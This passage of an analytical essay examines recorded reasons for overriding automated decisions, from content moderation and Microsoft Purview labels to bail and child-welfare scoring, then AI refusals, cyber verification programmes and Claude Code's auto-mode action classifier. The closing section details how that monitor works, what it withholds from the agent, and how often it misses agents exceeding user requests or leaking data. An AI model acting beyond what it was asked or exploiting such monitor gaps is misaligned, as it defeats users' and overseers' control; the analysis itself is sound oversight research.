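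Platforms can also show a recommended label to the person writing a post. In early 2021, Twitter tested a prompt that appeared when someone was about to send a reply that its classifier had flagged as offensive. The prompt showed the draft and let the person send, edit or delete it. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021) report on the six-week experiment in *Reconsidering Tweets*. Twitter randomly assigned 219,052 users to receive these prompts or not.

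Twitter users sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, revised 22% and cancelled 9%. Users in the prompted group sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the control group, and the total number of replies didn't change significantly. This reduction is much smaller than the 31% of prompted replies that users revised or cancelled, probably in part because Twitter prompted nobody more than twice a day. Users in the control group sent an average of 6.2 offensive replies each but wrote only about two that met the conditions for a prompt. Some revised replies may also have remained offensive.

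Unlike reviewers, authors know what they meant and want to publish it. An author who dismisses the prompt may be correcting a mistake by the classifier or may simply intend to be rude. Most dismissals were probably not corrections, because the classifier was seldom wrong by Twitter's standard. A majority of annotators had called 95% of an earlier sample of such replies toxic. People were most likely to revise or cancel a reply the first time they saw the prompt, and sent more replies unchanged with each further prompt.

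### What could help, and how long it takes

An explanation can show the reviewer why the software proposed a label. In the Snapchat experiment, highlighting words in colour saved moderators an average of 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%. Showing the text of the rule saved no time, and most moderators said they looked at it only when in doubt. With highlighting, nine of the 25 moderators became significantly faster and three became slower. Those three had seen the highlighted version first, before they were used to the experiment's posts, which differed from those they normally review.

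These explanations made moderators faster without making them more accurate. They came from human annotators, because the best model of the time produced reliable ones too rarely. A platform that generates its explanations with software may save less time and lead moderators to accept more mistakes.

Arguments for and against several labels greatly reduced the damage from wrong advice in the German experiment, but they took longer to read. When the software was right, the median time for a report was 236 seconds with the arguments and 204 seconds with a single suggestion. An extra half minute is acceptable for a difficult appeal but would nearly triple the time a Snapchat moderator spends on an ordinary post. The arguments also did not improve the written reasons people gave for their reports.

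Another approach is to make people think before they can accept a suggestion. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested interface features that do this, called cognitive forcing functions, and found that they reduced overreliance on AI more than simple explanations did. However, people's preferences did not match their performance, so a platform that asked reviewers which design they liked might reject the one that worked. The features also helped most among people who enjoy demanding mental work. A compulsory five-second pause would add 28% to the average time per post at Snapchat, or less than 3% if the tool used it on only one post in ten. Using the pause sparingly may also keep it effective. Twitter's users took less notice of a prompt after seeing it only a few times, and a reviewer might see hundreds in a day.

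A platform can also hide the label until the reviewer has entered her own verdict. Suppose she needs 18 seconds to judge a post, agrees with the software on 80% of posts, and must spend another ten seconds on each disagreement (the last two figures are invented). Her average time per post would rise by two seconds, or 11%, and she would lose any time an explanation might have saved on the first reading. After seeing the label, she might still switch to it even when her own verdict was right. But the platform would have both answers on record and could check a sample to see whether her changes were improvements.

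## Overrides with a recorded reason

If a platform hides the automated label until the reviewer has decided, it can compare the two verdicts, but to learn why they differ, it has to ask the reviewer. Microsoft Purview, a set of tools that companies and governments use to protect their documents, is a well-documented example of software that collects such reasons. The software applies or proposes a label, a person can change it, and some changes require an explanation. A moderation team would use the same mechanism, although Purview's labels classify how confidential a document is rather than whether it is abusive, and the person changing a label is usually someone working on the document.

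### How Purview asks for a reason

Each organisation creates and ranks its own labels, such as Public, General, Confidential and Highly Confidential. According to Microsoft's *Learn about sensitivity labels*, a label can encrypt a file, add a watermark or simply mark the file.

Suppose an employee types customers' credit card numbers into a Word document. If the administrator has set up an automatic label, the software applies "Confidential" and shows a notice. If the label is only recommended, the notice has a button to apply it and an X to close the notice, as Microsoft's *Sensitivity labels are automatically applied or recommended for your files and emails* explains. Word can also highlight the card numbers so the employee can delete them instead. Detection takes a few seconds to several minutes, and she can save or send the file in the meantime.

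In Microsoft's labeling system, a user must by default give a justification for removing a label or replacing it with a lower-ranked one, such as changing Confidential to Public. Raising a label requires no justification. The dialog offers ready-made reasons, such as "Previous label was incorrect", and a free-text option. *Downgrade justification dialog warns users to avoid adding sensitive information* describes a reminder that Microsoft added to the free-text option in 2022 because an explanation could itself reveal sensitive information.

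Administrators can read the reason next to the label change in the activity explorer tool. The log behind it has fields for the file, the old label, the rule and its version, the condition that triggered the rule, the user and the time. Microsoft fills the justification field only when a user lowers or removes a label. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Track Sensitivity Label Downgrades and Removals with Audit Log Data* (2024), another field seems to hold 1 for a raised label, 2 for a lowered one and 3 for a removed one. An administrator could use that field to find every lowered label without reading the justifications.

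Microsoft calls this approach "trust but verify" in its guidance for Australian government agencies. The employee's change takes effect at once, and the organisation can check it later. The organisation can also set the software to count lowered labels as a sign that an employee is a security risk, and to block her from sharing data if her risk level gets too high.

### Where the record has gaps

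An employee who accepts a recommended label and then lowers it is not prompted for a reason. Microsoft's *Known issues with sensitivity labels in Office*, last updated in May 2025, lists this fault as affecting all its Office applications and offers no workaround. Anyone who wants to learn from people's corrections therefore misses the reasons of those who first agreed with the software and then changed their minds.

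Other gaps come from the design. Office apps prompt for a justification only once per session, so an employee who lowers ten labels in a morning may explain just one. *Double downgrade of Sensitivity Labels* (Bollampally, 2025) describes lowering a label with a justification, then raising it and lowering it again without a second prompt. Purview also doesn't require a justification when someone moves between sublabels of the same parent label. That is harmless if the sublabels only mark different kinds of legal privilege, but not if one is for the whole staff and the other for the board.

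Sometimes the prompt appears when the user hasn't changed anything. In *Potential bug?*, Manoj K reported that clicking a document's current label opened the justification dialog. A person asked to explain a change she didn't make is likely to pick any answer that closes the dialog, and may do the same next time.

Some answers are also missing from the log. The guidance for Australian agencies states that the audit log records all label changes and their justifications, but Microsoft says elsewhere that SharePoint and OneDrive, its file storage and sharing services, are exceptions. If someone changes an email's label several times before sending it, Outlook logs only the last change.

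Software may reverse a correction even when the user has recorded a reason for it. Stanton (2024), in *Why does a sensitivity label that I have manually overridden keep getting reverted*, complained that Outlook often chose too restrictive a label for his replies. When he picked the right one and selected "Previous label was incorrect", the software sometimes changed it back while he was still typing. A Microsoft employee replied that this should not happen unless the organisation's policies conflicted or were misconfigured.

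In *Override manually applied labels and Remove labels with Auto-labeling* (2026), Microsoft announced that from mid-April administrators could let automatic labels replace ones that people had chosen, or have labels removed from files that no longer met the conditions for them. The option covers files stored in SharePoint and OneDrive and is off by default. It is useful when an organisation changes its rules and has thousands of old files to relabel. But Microsoft does not explain whether the software takes an employee's recorded reason into account before replacing her label, and the log lacks these reasons for files in both services.

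### What a moderation record needs

A moderation log needs much the same fields as Purview's, plus the classifier's score. Suppose the software gives the breast-cancer picture a score of 0.80 and recommends removing it, and the reviewer allows it. The entry could look like this (all details are invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Post 48213, image and caption as first published |
| Rule | Adult nudity, policy version of 1 March |
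| Score | 0.80 |
| Model version | Nudity classifier 7.2 |
| Decision | Software: remove. Reviewer: allow |
| Reason | Medical exception; heading in the image reads "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese |
| Person | Reviewer 117 |
| Time | 6 May, 14:32; shift began at 09:00 |

The item field has to preserve the post as the reviewer saw it, because the author might edit it later. The rule needs a version because a picture that violated it in February may be allowed in March. The score shows whether reviewers are correcting borderline cases, which might call for a different threshold, or cases where the classifier was confidently wrong, which a new threshold would not fix. Without the model version, engineers could spend weeks looking for a fault that an update has already removed.

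The platform needs to know who made each decision because reviewers differ. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of the Allegheny hotline, found that senior staff persistently sent a higher share of reports for investigation. An apparent change in the classifier may therefore only be a change in who was on duty. Recording the time of each decision and the start of the shift also lets the platform compare a reviewer's work in the first hour with the same reviewer's work in the sixth.

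The log should also include the recommendations that reviewers accepted. With only the overrides, a platform would know that reviewers had changed 200 nudity decisions last week, but not whether that was 200 out of 400 or out of 40,000.

### Why asking in one direction tilts decisions

Suppose a reviewer thinks that wrongly removing a post is as bad as wrongly allowing one, and counts either mistake as a cost of 1. She believes there is a probability p that the post breaks the rules. If she confirms the removal, her expected cost is 1 − p, the chance that the post is harmless. If she allows it, her expected cost is p, plus some amount f for the trouble of giving a reason and the risk that someone will criticise it. So she allows the post only if

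p + f < 1 − p, which means p < (1 − f) / 2

When she doesn't have to give a reason, f is 0, and she allows every post that she thinks is more likely harmless than not. If f is 0.2, she allows a post only when p is below 0.4. If 100 posts have p between 0.4 and 0.5, averaging 0.45, allowing them all would leave 45 violations up, whereas confirming the removals would take down 55 harmless posts. The reason requirement therefore causes ten extra mistakes.

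Ten mistakes in 100 close calls may be tolerable, but f is unlikely to stay constant over a shift. If writing a sentence feels three times as burdensome at the end of the day, f rises to 0.6, and the reviewer will allow a post only if she is at least 80% sure it is harmless. For posts with p between 0.2 and 0.5, averaging 0.35, 65 of every 100 removals she confirms would be wrong. If she allowed all 100 posts instead, she would make 35 mistakes.

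Purview's rule favours the more restrictive label, whether software or a person chose it. A platform could instead require a reason for every override, including one that takes down a post the software had passed. This would make agreeing with the software the easier choice every time, although it seems fairer. To remove that bias, the platform would also have to require a reason when the reviewer agrees, so that the effort of giving one, f, appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels out.

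An organisation may want to make cautious recommendations harder to override than lenient ones, because it cannot take back a leaked file but can usually correct an overcautious label the next day. The Allegheny child welfare hotline has similarly favoured investigation. *Using algorithms in child welfare*, from Child Welfare Monitor, describes how staff needed a supervisor's approval to override a "high risk" recommendation to investigate, but not to override a "low risk" recommendation to close the case. A county could defend this if it fears missing a case of abuse more than making an unnecessary visit. In moderation, the argument for favouring removal depends on which rule a post may have broken. It is much stronger for a suspected threat of violence than for nudity, where the wrongly removed posts include pictures that might help someone find a tumour.

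Asking for a reason can also easily bias decisions against the organisation's own policy. Australian government rules require agencies to set the security classification "at the lowest reasonable level", so a label that is too high is also a mistake. Purview's prompt does nothing to discourage labels that are too high and makes them slightly harder to correct.

### Does giving a reason make people think?

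Asking for a reason is partly meant to make the reviewer stop and check her judgement. A menu of reasons can easily fail at this, because "Previous label was incorrect" fits nearly every override and choosing it takes no more thought than the override did. Bainbridge similarly described operators who could write down readings without noticing what they were.

In medicine, prescribing software often lets a doctor override a safety alert if she selects or types a reason. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, had a sample of these overrides assessed for whether they were clinically appropriate. On average, 53% were appropriate, ranging from 12% for alerts about patients' kidney function to 92% for alerts about allergies.

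Doctors who gave reasons still made many poor overrides, but there was no comparison group of doctors who gave none, so the rate might have been worse without reasons. The wide range suggests that the quality of the alerts mattered a lot. If most allergy alerts are false alarms, a doctor can override nearly all of them and nearly always be right, whatever reason she enters. A moderation team that found a 92% rate for one rule should probably fix the classifier before asking reviewers to write longer explanations.

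Better decisions don't always come with better explanations either. In the German reporting experiment, the balanced arguments improved people's answers but not their written reasons.

The timing of the question probably matters too. A reviewer who has already clicked "allow" has a motive to defend her choice, and can give whichever reason is quickest. If the screen first asks what the text in the image says, or which exception might apply, she has to look at the evidence while she can still change her mind. But this takes time on every post, including the many where the answer is obvious.

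### Does it make people answerable?

A log entry with a name on it also lets others question the decision later. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether expecting to be questioned changes how people use automation in a simulated flying task. Participants held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation bias errors. They were less likely to miss a problem that the automation had not reported or to follow a wrong instruction from it.

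However, these participants were accountable for being right, whereas a reviewer who must explain only her overrides is accountable for disagreeing with the software. If she accepts a wrong recommendation, she leaves no explanation to examine and can say she followed the software. Requiring reasons only for overrides could therefore encourage the bias that accountability reduced in the experiment.

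Bail decisions in Kentucky suggest that this kind of protection matters to professionals. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant must pay money to leave jail before trial. Kentucky judges could already see an algorithm's estimate of the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. In June 2011 a new law made no money bail the default for defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges could depart from the default but had to explain why.

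Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases that received the new recommendation with high-risk cases that did not. Decisions without money bail rose by 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Judges interested only in the prediction should not have changed their decisions, because the risk estimate was the same as before. Part of the increase could have come from judges who had ignored the estimates until the law made them look. Albright calculated that judges had already used the estimates in about 80% of cases, and put the effect of the recommendation itself at 30% to 40% for defendants near the cut-off for high risk.

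A further comparison supports this. Decisions without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points among people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, even though judges hardly needed an algorithm to see that their risk was low. Albright's explanation is that if a released defendant commits a crime, the recommendation shifts part of the blame from the judge to whoever designed it. But the default and the duty to explain departures from it took effect together, so the study cannot show how much of the change came from judges wanting to avoid the explanation.

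The effect also faded. Megan Stevenson, a law professor who studied the same reform, found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the reform began, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," she told The Intercept (2020). Albright's data end in 2013, which may be why the effect in that study looks so strong.

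According to a summary of Stevenson's findings from the American Constitution Society (2018), the median judge released only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, overruling the default about two-thirds of the time. If judges had always followed the default, the share of these defendants who got out of jail before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points. It rose by four, from 63% to 67%. So a duty to give reasons does not stop people who have a strong motive to override, such as judges who fear headlines about a released defendant.

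Requiring a recorded reason may also fail to stop unfair overrides. In a presentation of the Kentucky results, Albright reports that judges departed from the lenient default more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same algorithmic risk. Someone reviewing a log can see this kind of pattern only by looking at many decisions together, because each explanation might seem reasonable on its own.

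At Allegheny County's hotline, a supervisor approves overrides at the time of the decision. The county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018) addresses whether caseworkers would be afraid to "defy the score". In practice, staff followed the mandatory label in 61% of cases between December 2016 and November 2018 and overrode it in the other 39%, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). The county later added a default of closing low-risk cases without an investigation. Its *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) reports that supervisors regularly overrode both this default and the mandatory label.

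The 39% figure shows that requiring a second person's approval did not make the recommendation binding, but it does not show whether the overrides were right. De-Arteaga and colleagues' findings are only partly reassuring on this point, because staff were worse at discounting scores that were too high, and those scores produce unnecessary mandatory labels.

Answerability also requires someone to read the log. Many hospitals let staff open a patient's record without the usual permission in an emergency if they enter a reason, an arrangement often called "breaking the glass". Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs*, examined a hospital system where staff used such exceptions so often that they had become routine. The log was huge and many of its reasons were ready-made or uninformative, so nobody could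 realistically have searched it for misuse. A moderation team with thousands of overrides a day would soon have the same problem, and reviewers would probably notice that nobody asked about their explanations.

### Do reasons help correct the classifier?

When a reviewer allows the breast-cancer picture, engineers learn that "remove" was the wrong label. The recorded reason helps them identify what kind of mistake it was. If reviewers cite text inside an image in 300 overrides in a week, the classifier probably doesn't read such text well. If most of the overrides involve one dialect, it needs training examples in that dialect.

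Some overrides respond to a change in circumstances or rules rather than a mistake by the software. Microsoft's guidance gives the example of an embargoed press release, which is sensitive until it is published and harmless afterwards. The software was right to label it sensitive, even though a person later correctly lowers the label. If engineers used that change as a training example of an error, they would teach the classifier to ignore embargoes. Moderation has similar cases, such as when a platform restores a post because the platform's rules have changed.

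On Reddit, where giving a reason is optional, most moderation decisions in one large sample had no interpretable reason recorded. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, studied five years of public moderation logs from 24 Reddit communities, covering approvals and removals up to November 2022. Of 3.7 million moderated comments, 594,000, or 16%, had an interpretable reason attached to any of the actions on them. Bots generated some of these reasons, so the share of comments for which a person explained a decision must be smaller. The communities had all volunteered to publish their logs, and most were about politics or other controversial subjects, so other communities may record reasons more or less often.

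The reasons were also hard to count because there were about 29,000 different texts. Alipour and colleagues used software to group texts with very similar wording into 472 clusters, then assigned each cluster to a type of rule by hand. "Possible hate speech" and "racial slur", for instance, both went under hate speech. Almost 40% of the comments were in the log only because moderators had put the whole conversation under review, so many entries still did not explain what was wrong with a particular comment.

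Some of the most useful reasons came from the software. Reddit's AutoModerator, a bot that applies rules written by each community's moderators, removed a comment containing the phrase "too entrenched in education". The log entry reads "Transgender Topic ban; Matched: 'tren'". Anyone who reads it can see that the filter matched four letters inside an unrelated word, and can fix the rule by making it match whole words only. A human moderator's note that the comment was fine would not have revealed the cause. For simple filters, a log of the matched text can provide much of the diagnosis without taking any of the reviewers' time. A neural network has no matched text to log, so a person's explanation is more useful there.

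A record of overrides can't reveal mistakes that people let stand. AutoModerator removed comments such as "I'm scrolling comments like an idiot" because of the word "idiot", and moderators of political communities rarely disputed such removals. An engineer who looked only at overrides would conclude that the filter worked well there. To find these mistakes, the platform has to check a sample of the decisions that reviewers accepted.

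Engineers also have to use the reasons they receive. Stanton repeatedly marked the software's label as wrong, using the reasons it provided, but it kept applying the same label. Whatever the cause in his case, a user who sees that happen has little incentive to choose the next reason carefully.

### The cost of asking

The main objection to recorded reasons is that they discourage people from making correct overrides. Snapchat moderators average 18 seconds per post, which is 1,600 posts in an eight-hour shift without breaks. If a reviewer overrides the software on a fifth of them and spends 15 seconds on each reason (both figures are invented), her 320 explanations take 80 minutes. Her employer may also count the posts she completes, and the time she spends writing reasons would lower that count.

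The frequent overrides in Kentucky and Allegheny only partly address the concern that having to record a reason discourages overrides. Those decisions were about jail and the safety of children, and the people making them had professional standing and often strong views. A contractor deciding whether a joke breaks a harassment rule may have neither, and even the small burden of recording a reason could change her decision.

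Letting reviewers pick a reason from a menu would reduce the burden, since it takes only a second or two. But ready-made answers easily become useless, as the hospital logs show, so the options should name facts that someone could check, such as "medical context", "quotes a slur to criticise it" or "wrong translation", with a free-text field for other reasons. Even a good menu needs revision, because an option that reviewers choose for half of all overrides probably covers several different problems.

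Sampling reduces the burden further. If the reviewer has to explain only one override in ten, chosen at random after she has committed to her decision, the explanations take eight minutes per shift instead of 80. In the inequality above, an f of 0.2 falls to an expected 0.02, so she allows any post with p below 0.49. She also can't switch to the software's answer to avoid explaining an override that has been selected. However, sampling records fewer reasons. A fault behind one override in ten would appear about ten times in 100 sampled reasons, but a fault behind one in 200 would have a 60% chance of not appearing at all.

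Asking for reasons for some agreements too makes the reviewer accountable for accuracy, as in Skitka and colleagues' experiment, and not only for disagreeing. Most agreements are routine, so asking about every one would waste time. Suppose the platform asks about one override in five and one agreement in 20. On the figures above, that gives 64 reasons of each kind and takes 32 minutes per shift. A question is four times as likely after an override as after an agreement, but both are rare enough that the reviewer's cut-off moves only from 0.5 to 0.485.

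For most moderation queues, this seems a better design than Purview's. It collects fewer reasons for overrides, but they are less likely to come from someone who is tired of answering, and auditors can use the reasons for agreeing to catch a reviewer who has stopped looking at the posts. But the argument rests on arithmetic and on experiments in other fields, so a platform would need to test the design on its own reviewers. Requiring a reason for every override makes more sense where overrides are rare and a mistake could do serious harm, for example when someone releases an account that the software has locked on suspicion of child abuse, because an extra 15 seconds matters very little in such cases.

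## Overriding refusals by AI systems

When an AI model refuses a request, the person who made the request is usually the one who explains why the model should have complied, and often no reviewer is involved. Whether anyone can act on that explanation depends on which part of the system refused the request.

### The model, the classifier and the account

A model can refuse a request on its own. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes how the company trains its Claude models on a set of ethical principles, called a constitution, and on feedback from human trainers, so that they learn to judge requests instead of checking them against a list of banned topics. A user can sometimes reverse a refusal by giving the model a fact it lacked, such as that the program she wants to test is her own. If that fails, the company would have to retrain the model or give her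 access to one that refuses less.

A separate classifier can also stop or reroute a request that the model would have answered, as in the penetration-test example. The user then sees a notice that OpenAI calls a system-level safety message, to distinguish it from a model-level refusal, in which the model replies but declines to help. The company can reverse such blocks by retuning the classifier or approving the user's account.

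An account suspension blocks all of a user's requests. Anthropic's listed grounds for a ban include repeated policy violations, creating an account in an unsupported location and breaching its terms of service. The user can appeal, and the company's Safeguards team can then investigate and restore the account.

Like a shadow-banned user, someone who doesn't know about a refusal cannot contest it. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company changed course in June and said it would tell users when it rejects or downgrades their requests over national security concerns. A refusal that users can see can still be confusing. In April 2026, security researchers complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and running software, had begun blocking work it had accepted days earlier (PiunikaWeb, 2026). One researcher got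 the same error in every session they tried to resume.

### Why a requester's reason is weaker evidence

A reviewer who restores a post gains little from the decision, and a colleague can check her reason against the post. But someone who asks an AI model for help attacking a computer network gets that help if the model's refusal is overridden. The model also can't directly check the facts that matter most, such as who owns the network and what the user will do with the answer.

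Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should count:

odds after = odds before × (share of honest users who could offer it / share of attackers who could offer it)

Suppose a classifier has blocked 1,000 requests, 900 from people defending systems and 100 from attackers (all numbers here are invented). The odds that a given request came from a defender are then 9 to 1. If 95% of defenders and 90% of attackers say their purpose is defensive, the odds for someone who says this are 9 × 0.95 / 0.90, or 9.5 to 1, so the statement gives the company almost no information. If 80% of defenders but only 2% of attackers can pass an identity and background check, the odds for someone who passes are 9 × 0.80 / 0.02, or 360 to 1.

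### One researcher, three designs

Suppose an independent researcher finds a flaw in a free software library that many hospitals use. Before reporting it, she asks a model to help her confirm on her own computer that an attacker could exploit it. A classifier blocks the request, which is a false positive.

If the company accepts a self-declared purpose, the defender ticks "authorised security research" and resumes work in seconds. So do 854 of the other defenders in the example and 90 of the attackers. The declaration has some deterrent value because it leaves a record, and a false declaration could have consequences. OpenAI, for example, makes the answers in an organisation's application part of its contract with that organisation. But the threat of consequences works best on organisations with a reputation and money to lose.

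Under verified identity, the researcher shows her passport once, waits for approval and then works with fewer blocks. This design unblocks 720 defenders and two attackers. Of the 278 requests that remain blocked, 180 (65%) come from defenders who lacked the right papers, so failing the check is poor evidence of bad intent. Passing it doesn't prove good conduct, because a passport only confirms the researcher's identity, and she may not have permission to test a particular system. An attacker might also take over a verified account.

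In human review, someone reads the blocked request and decides on that request alone, so an approval doesn't commit the company to trusting the researcher's next one. She could show the reviewer the flaw, her test set-up and her correspondence with the library's maintainers, which are the best evidence about the task itself. However, she would have to reveal a dangerous flaw that nobody has fixed yet, and the reviewer would need enough expertise to understand it. At ten minutes per case, the 1,000 requests would take 167 hours, or about 21 eight-hour shifts. A reviewer who handles such cases all day may also tire, which would give an attacker with a plausible story a better chance of approval.

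For work like hers, identity verification seems the most practical basis, with human review for people the check wrongly excludes. OpenAI and Anthropic have both built their programmes mainly on verification, though they offer less of such review.

### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*). The programme is now part of Daybreak, the company's set of security products. OpenAI created the programme because legitimate defensive work can look like the activity a model is trained to restrict, according to Ticong (2026) in *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models*.

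There are two tiers. Daybreak Blue covers common defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking that a repair works. Daybreak Red covers advanced security assessments and gives access to specialised models, but only organisations can apply. Individuals applying for Blue need a paid plan, a physical security key for signing in and an identity check. The check includes a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The security key makes it harder for someone else to take over an approved account.

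Approval alone does not reduce refusals. OpenAI explains that the reduction is off by default, and an administrator has to enable it for an organisation's users or projects. In the company's coding app, the user also has to turn it on before making a request. The reduction also depends on the model. An individual with Blue gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but the more capable GPT-6 Astra keeps its standard safeguards. Some blocks remain even with Red. A customer who thinks a block is wrong can send OpenAI's support staff the error message and a short description of the task without confidential details.

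Support staff can investigate a block, but they cannot override a failed verification or tell the applicant which check she failed. After finding a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the affected Blue accounts, apologised and invited their owners to reapply, but did not promise to approve them again.

### Anthropic's verification programme

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), updated on 6 October, sets out three tiers:

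| Tier | Typical work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on a client's or employer's systems, developing exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | None |

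The hospital researcher could apply for Defense Access with a government photo ID and, if asked, a live selfie. If her work moved from confirming flaws to developing exploits, she would need Red Team Access, and she could not apply for that on her own, however good her record. Organisations seeking that tier must supply evidence that others can check, such as a testing accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. Anthropic reviews applications for the highest tier with the US government.

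Every tier prohibits some uses, including mass destruction of data, extortion and any request with a stated malicious intent. Approved users may still encounter refusals and classifier blocks on permitted work. Another version of the page, also from October, lists reasons why Anthropic may turn an organisation down, such as its legal environment or a customer base made up mainly of military, intelligence or police agencies. According to that version, the programme requires human review of automated safety flags by default. People therefore review individual cases to find misuse by approved customers rather than to release blocked requests.

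A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, an earlier description of the programme, acknowledged that the company expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake, and it offered a form for reports and appeals. Neither company's programme pages give the number of applications, approvals, rejections or corrected mistakes, so it is impossible to tell how often the companies reject eligible applicants by mistake.

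### Appeals against banned accounts

Account bans are the only kind of refusal for which Anthropic publishes counts. A banned user can appeal by logging in to the disabled account and filling in a form, which the Safeguards team reviews. In the second half of 2024, Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts, received 36,000 appeals and overturned 1,500 bans, or 4.2% of appeals (Anthropic, 2025). In the same months of 2025, it banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, or 3.3% of appeals.

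For January to June 2026, Anthropic (2026) reports 11.4 million bans, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals, which is 10.6% of appeals. Bans had risen almost eightfold in half a year, and the reversal rate had tripled. The rate may have risen because the company's detection became less accurate as it caught more accounts, because the staff who handle appeals became more generous, or because the new bans affected more people with a good case and a reason to complain. The published totals don't separate bans by cause, so they can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

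About 3.5% of banned users appealed in that period. The 42,000 reversals amount to 0.4% of all bans, but if the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, there would have been 1.2 million mistakes. The true number is probably much lower, since many users who didn't appeal knew why they had been banned, but the appeals alone are not enough to estimate it.

The same transparency page has no counts of model refusals or classifier blocks, and neither do OpenAI's pages on Daybreak. These are probably the decisions that users encounter most often, but they have no public override rate.

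### Auto mode, a refusal system with a way back to the user

Anthropic has published far more about the controls in Claude Code, an agent that carries out tasks through a series of actions, such as editing files and running commands. Claude Code originally asked the user to approve most of these actions, and users accepted nearly all the prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* presents auto mode, in which a classifier decides instead of the user, as a response to this "approval fatigue". Auto mode has been the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans since August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

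The system first lets through actions that can do little damage, such as reading files or editing files inside the project, where the user can inspect and undo changes later. Most other actions, such as commands that reach the internet or delete something outside the project, go to the classifier, which works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers only yes or no and is told to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, a slower second stage examines the same material and reasons through the case before deciding.

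The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent, which is requesting approval, cannot influence the verdict by arguing that an action is safe. The classifier did worse when Anthropic tested a version that included the agent's messages and the results of the agent's earlier actions.

If the classifier refuses an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer route. The user can keep working on something else. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops and hands decisions back to the user, or ends the process if there is no user to ask. According to Anthropic, an action also does not run if it gets no verdict, for example because the check timed out.

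Users can override many of Claude Code's refusals, according to Anthropic's documentation. Claude Code lists recently denied actions, and a user can mark one for another attempt without giving a reason. A direct instruction is enough to authorise most destructive actions. Asking the agent to "clean up the repo" does not authorise it to overwrite the project's shared history, but asking for that exact action does. The classifier used in auto mode never approves actions in a stricter class, which by default covers sending code or secrets to an outside destination. To carry out one of these actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. An employer can add rules to this class that its developers cannot remove.

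Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| Test | After the fast filter | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff's agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed, 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed, 1,000 artificial cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts wrongful blocks from 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless actions, but it also releases some dangerous actions that the fast filter had caught. The full system missed about nine of the 52 actions from real sessions in which an agent went beyond what the user had asked. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

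In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated a vague request, or the user's approval of a similar earlier action, as permission for the action at hand. A tired reviewer might make the same mistake, though for a different reason.

Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checks every action, and it still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes. Auto mode is a clear improvement for people who had switched off all the prompts. The company's later evidence is more favourable. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did. In a test with artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety firm, improvements to the classifier reduced its miss rate from 12% to 7%, though Anthropic warns that the 7% does not apply to ordinary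 use. None of these results replaces the 17%, because they come from different kinds of cases.

### Which refusals should be open to override

Auto mode can take the user's word because the files at risk are usually hers. A user who tells the agent to delete her own project is giving permission herself, but a user who tells a model that a hospital has authorised her to attack its network is only reporting the hospital's permission, and the hospital bears the loss if she is lying. The most useful dividing line seems to be whether the user has the authority to accept the damage. If she does, her statement should be enough, but it should count for much less if the damage would fall on other people. Company code complicates this because an employee may not have the authority to publish it, which is a good reason to let employers set rules that employees cannot remove.

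For requests that could harm others, the earlier odds give a rough test. Let B be the benefit of helping one honest user and H the harm from helping one attacker. Releasing a group of requests does more good than harm if

H / B < honest users released / attackers released

When users declare their own purpose, the policy fails if one successful attacker does more than 9.5 times as much harm as one honest user does good. With verified identity, that limit rises to 360. An extra explanation of a known flaw might stay under that limit, but help with shutting down a power grid would exceed it, so even two attackers among 722 approved users would be too many.

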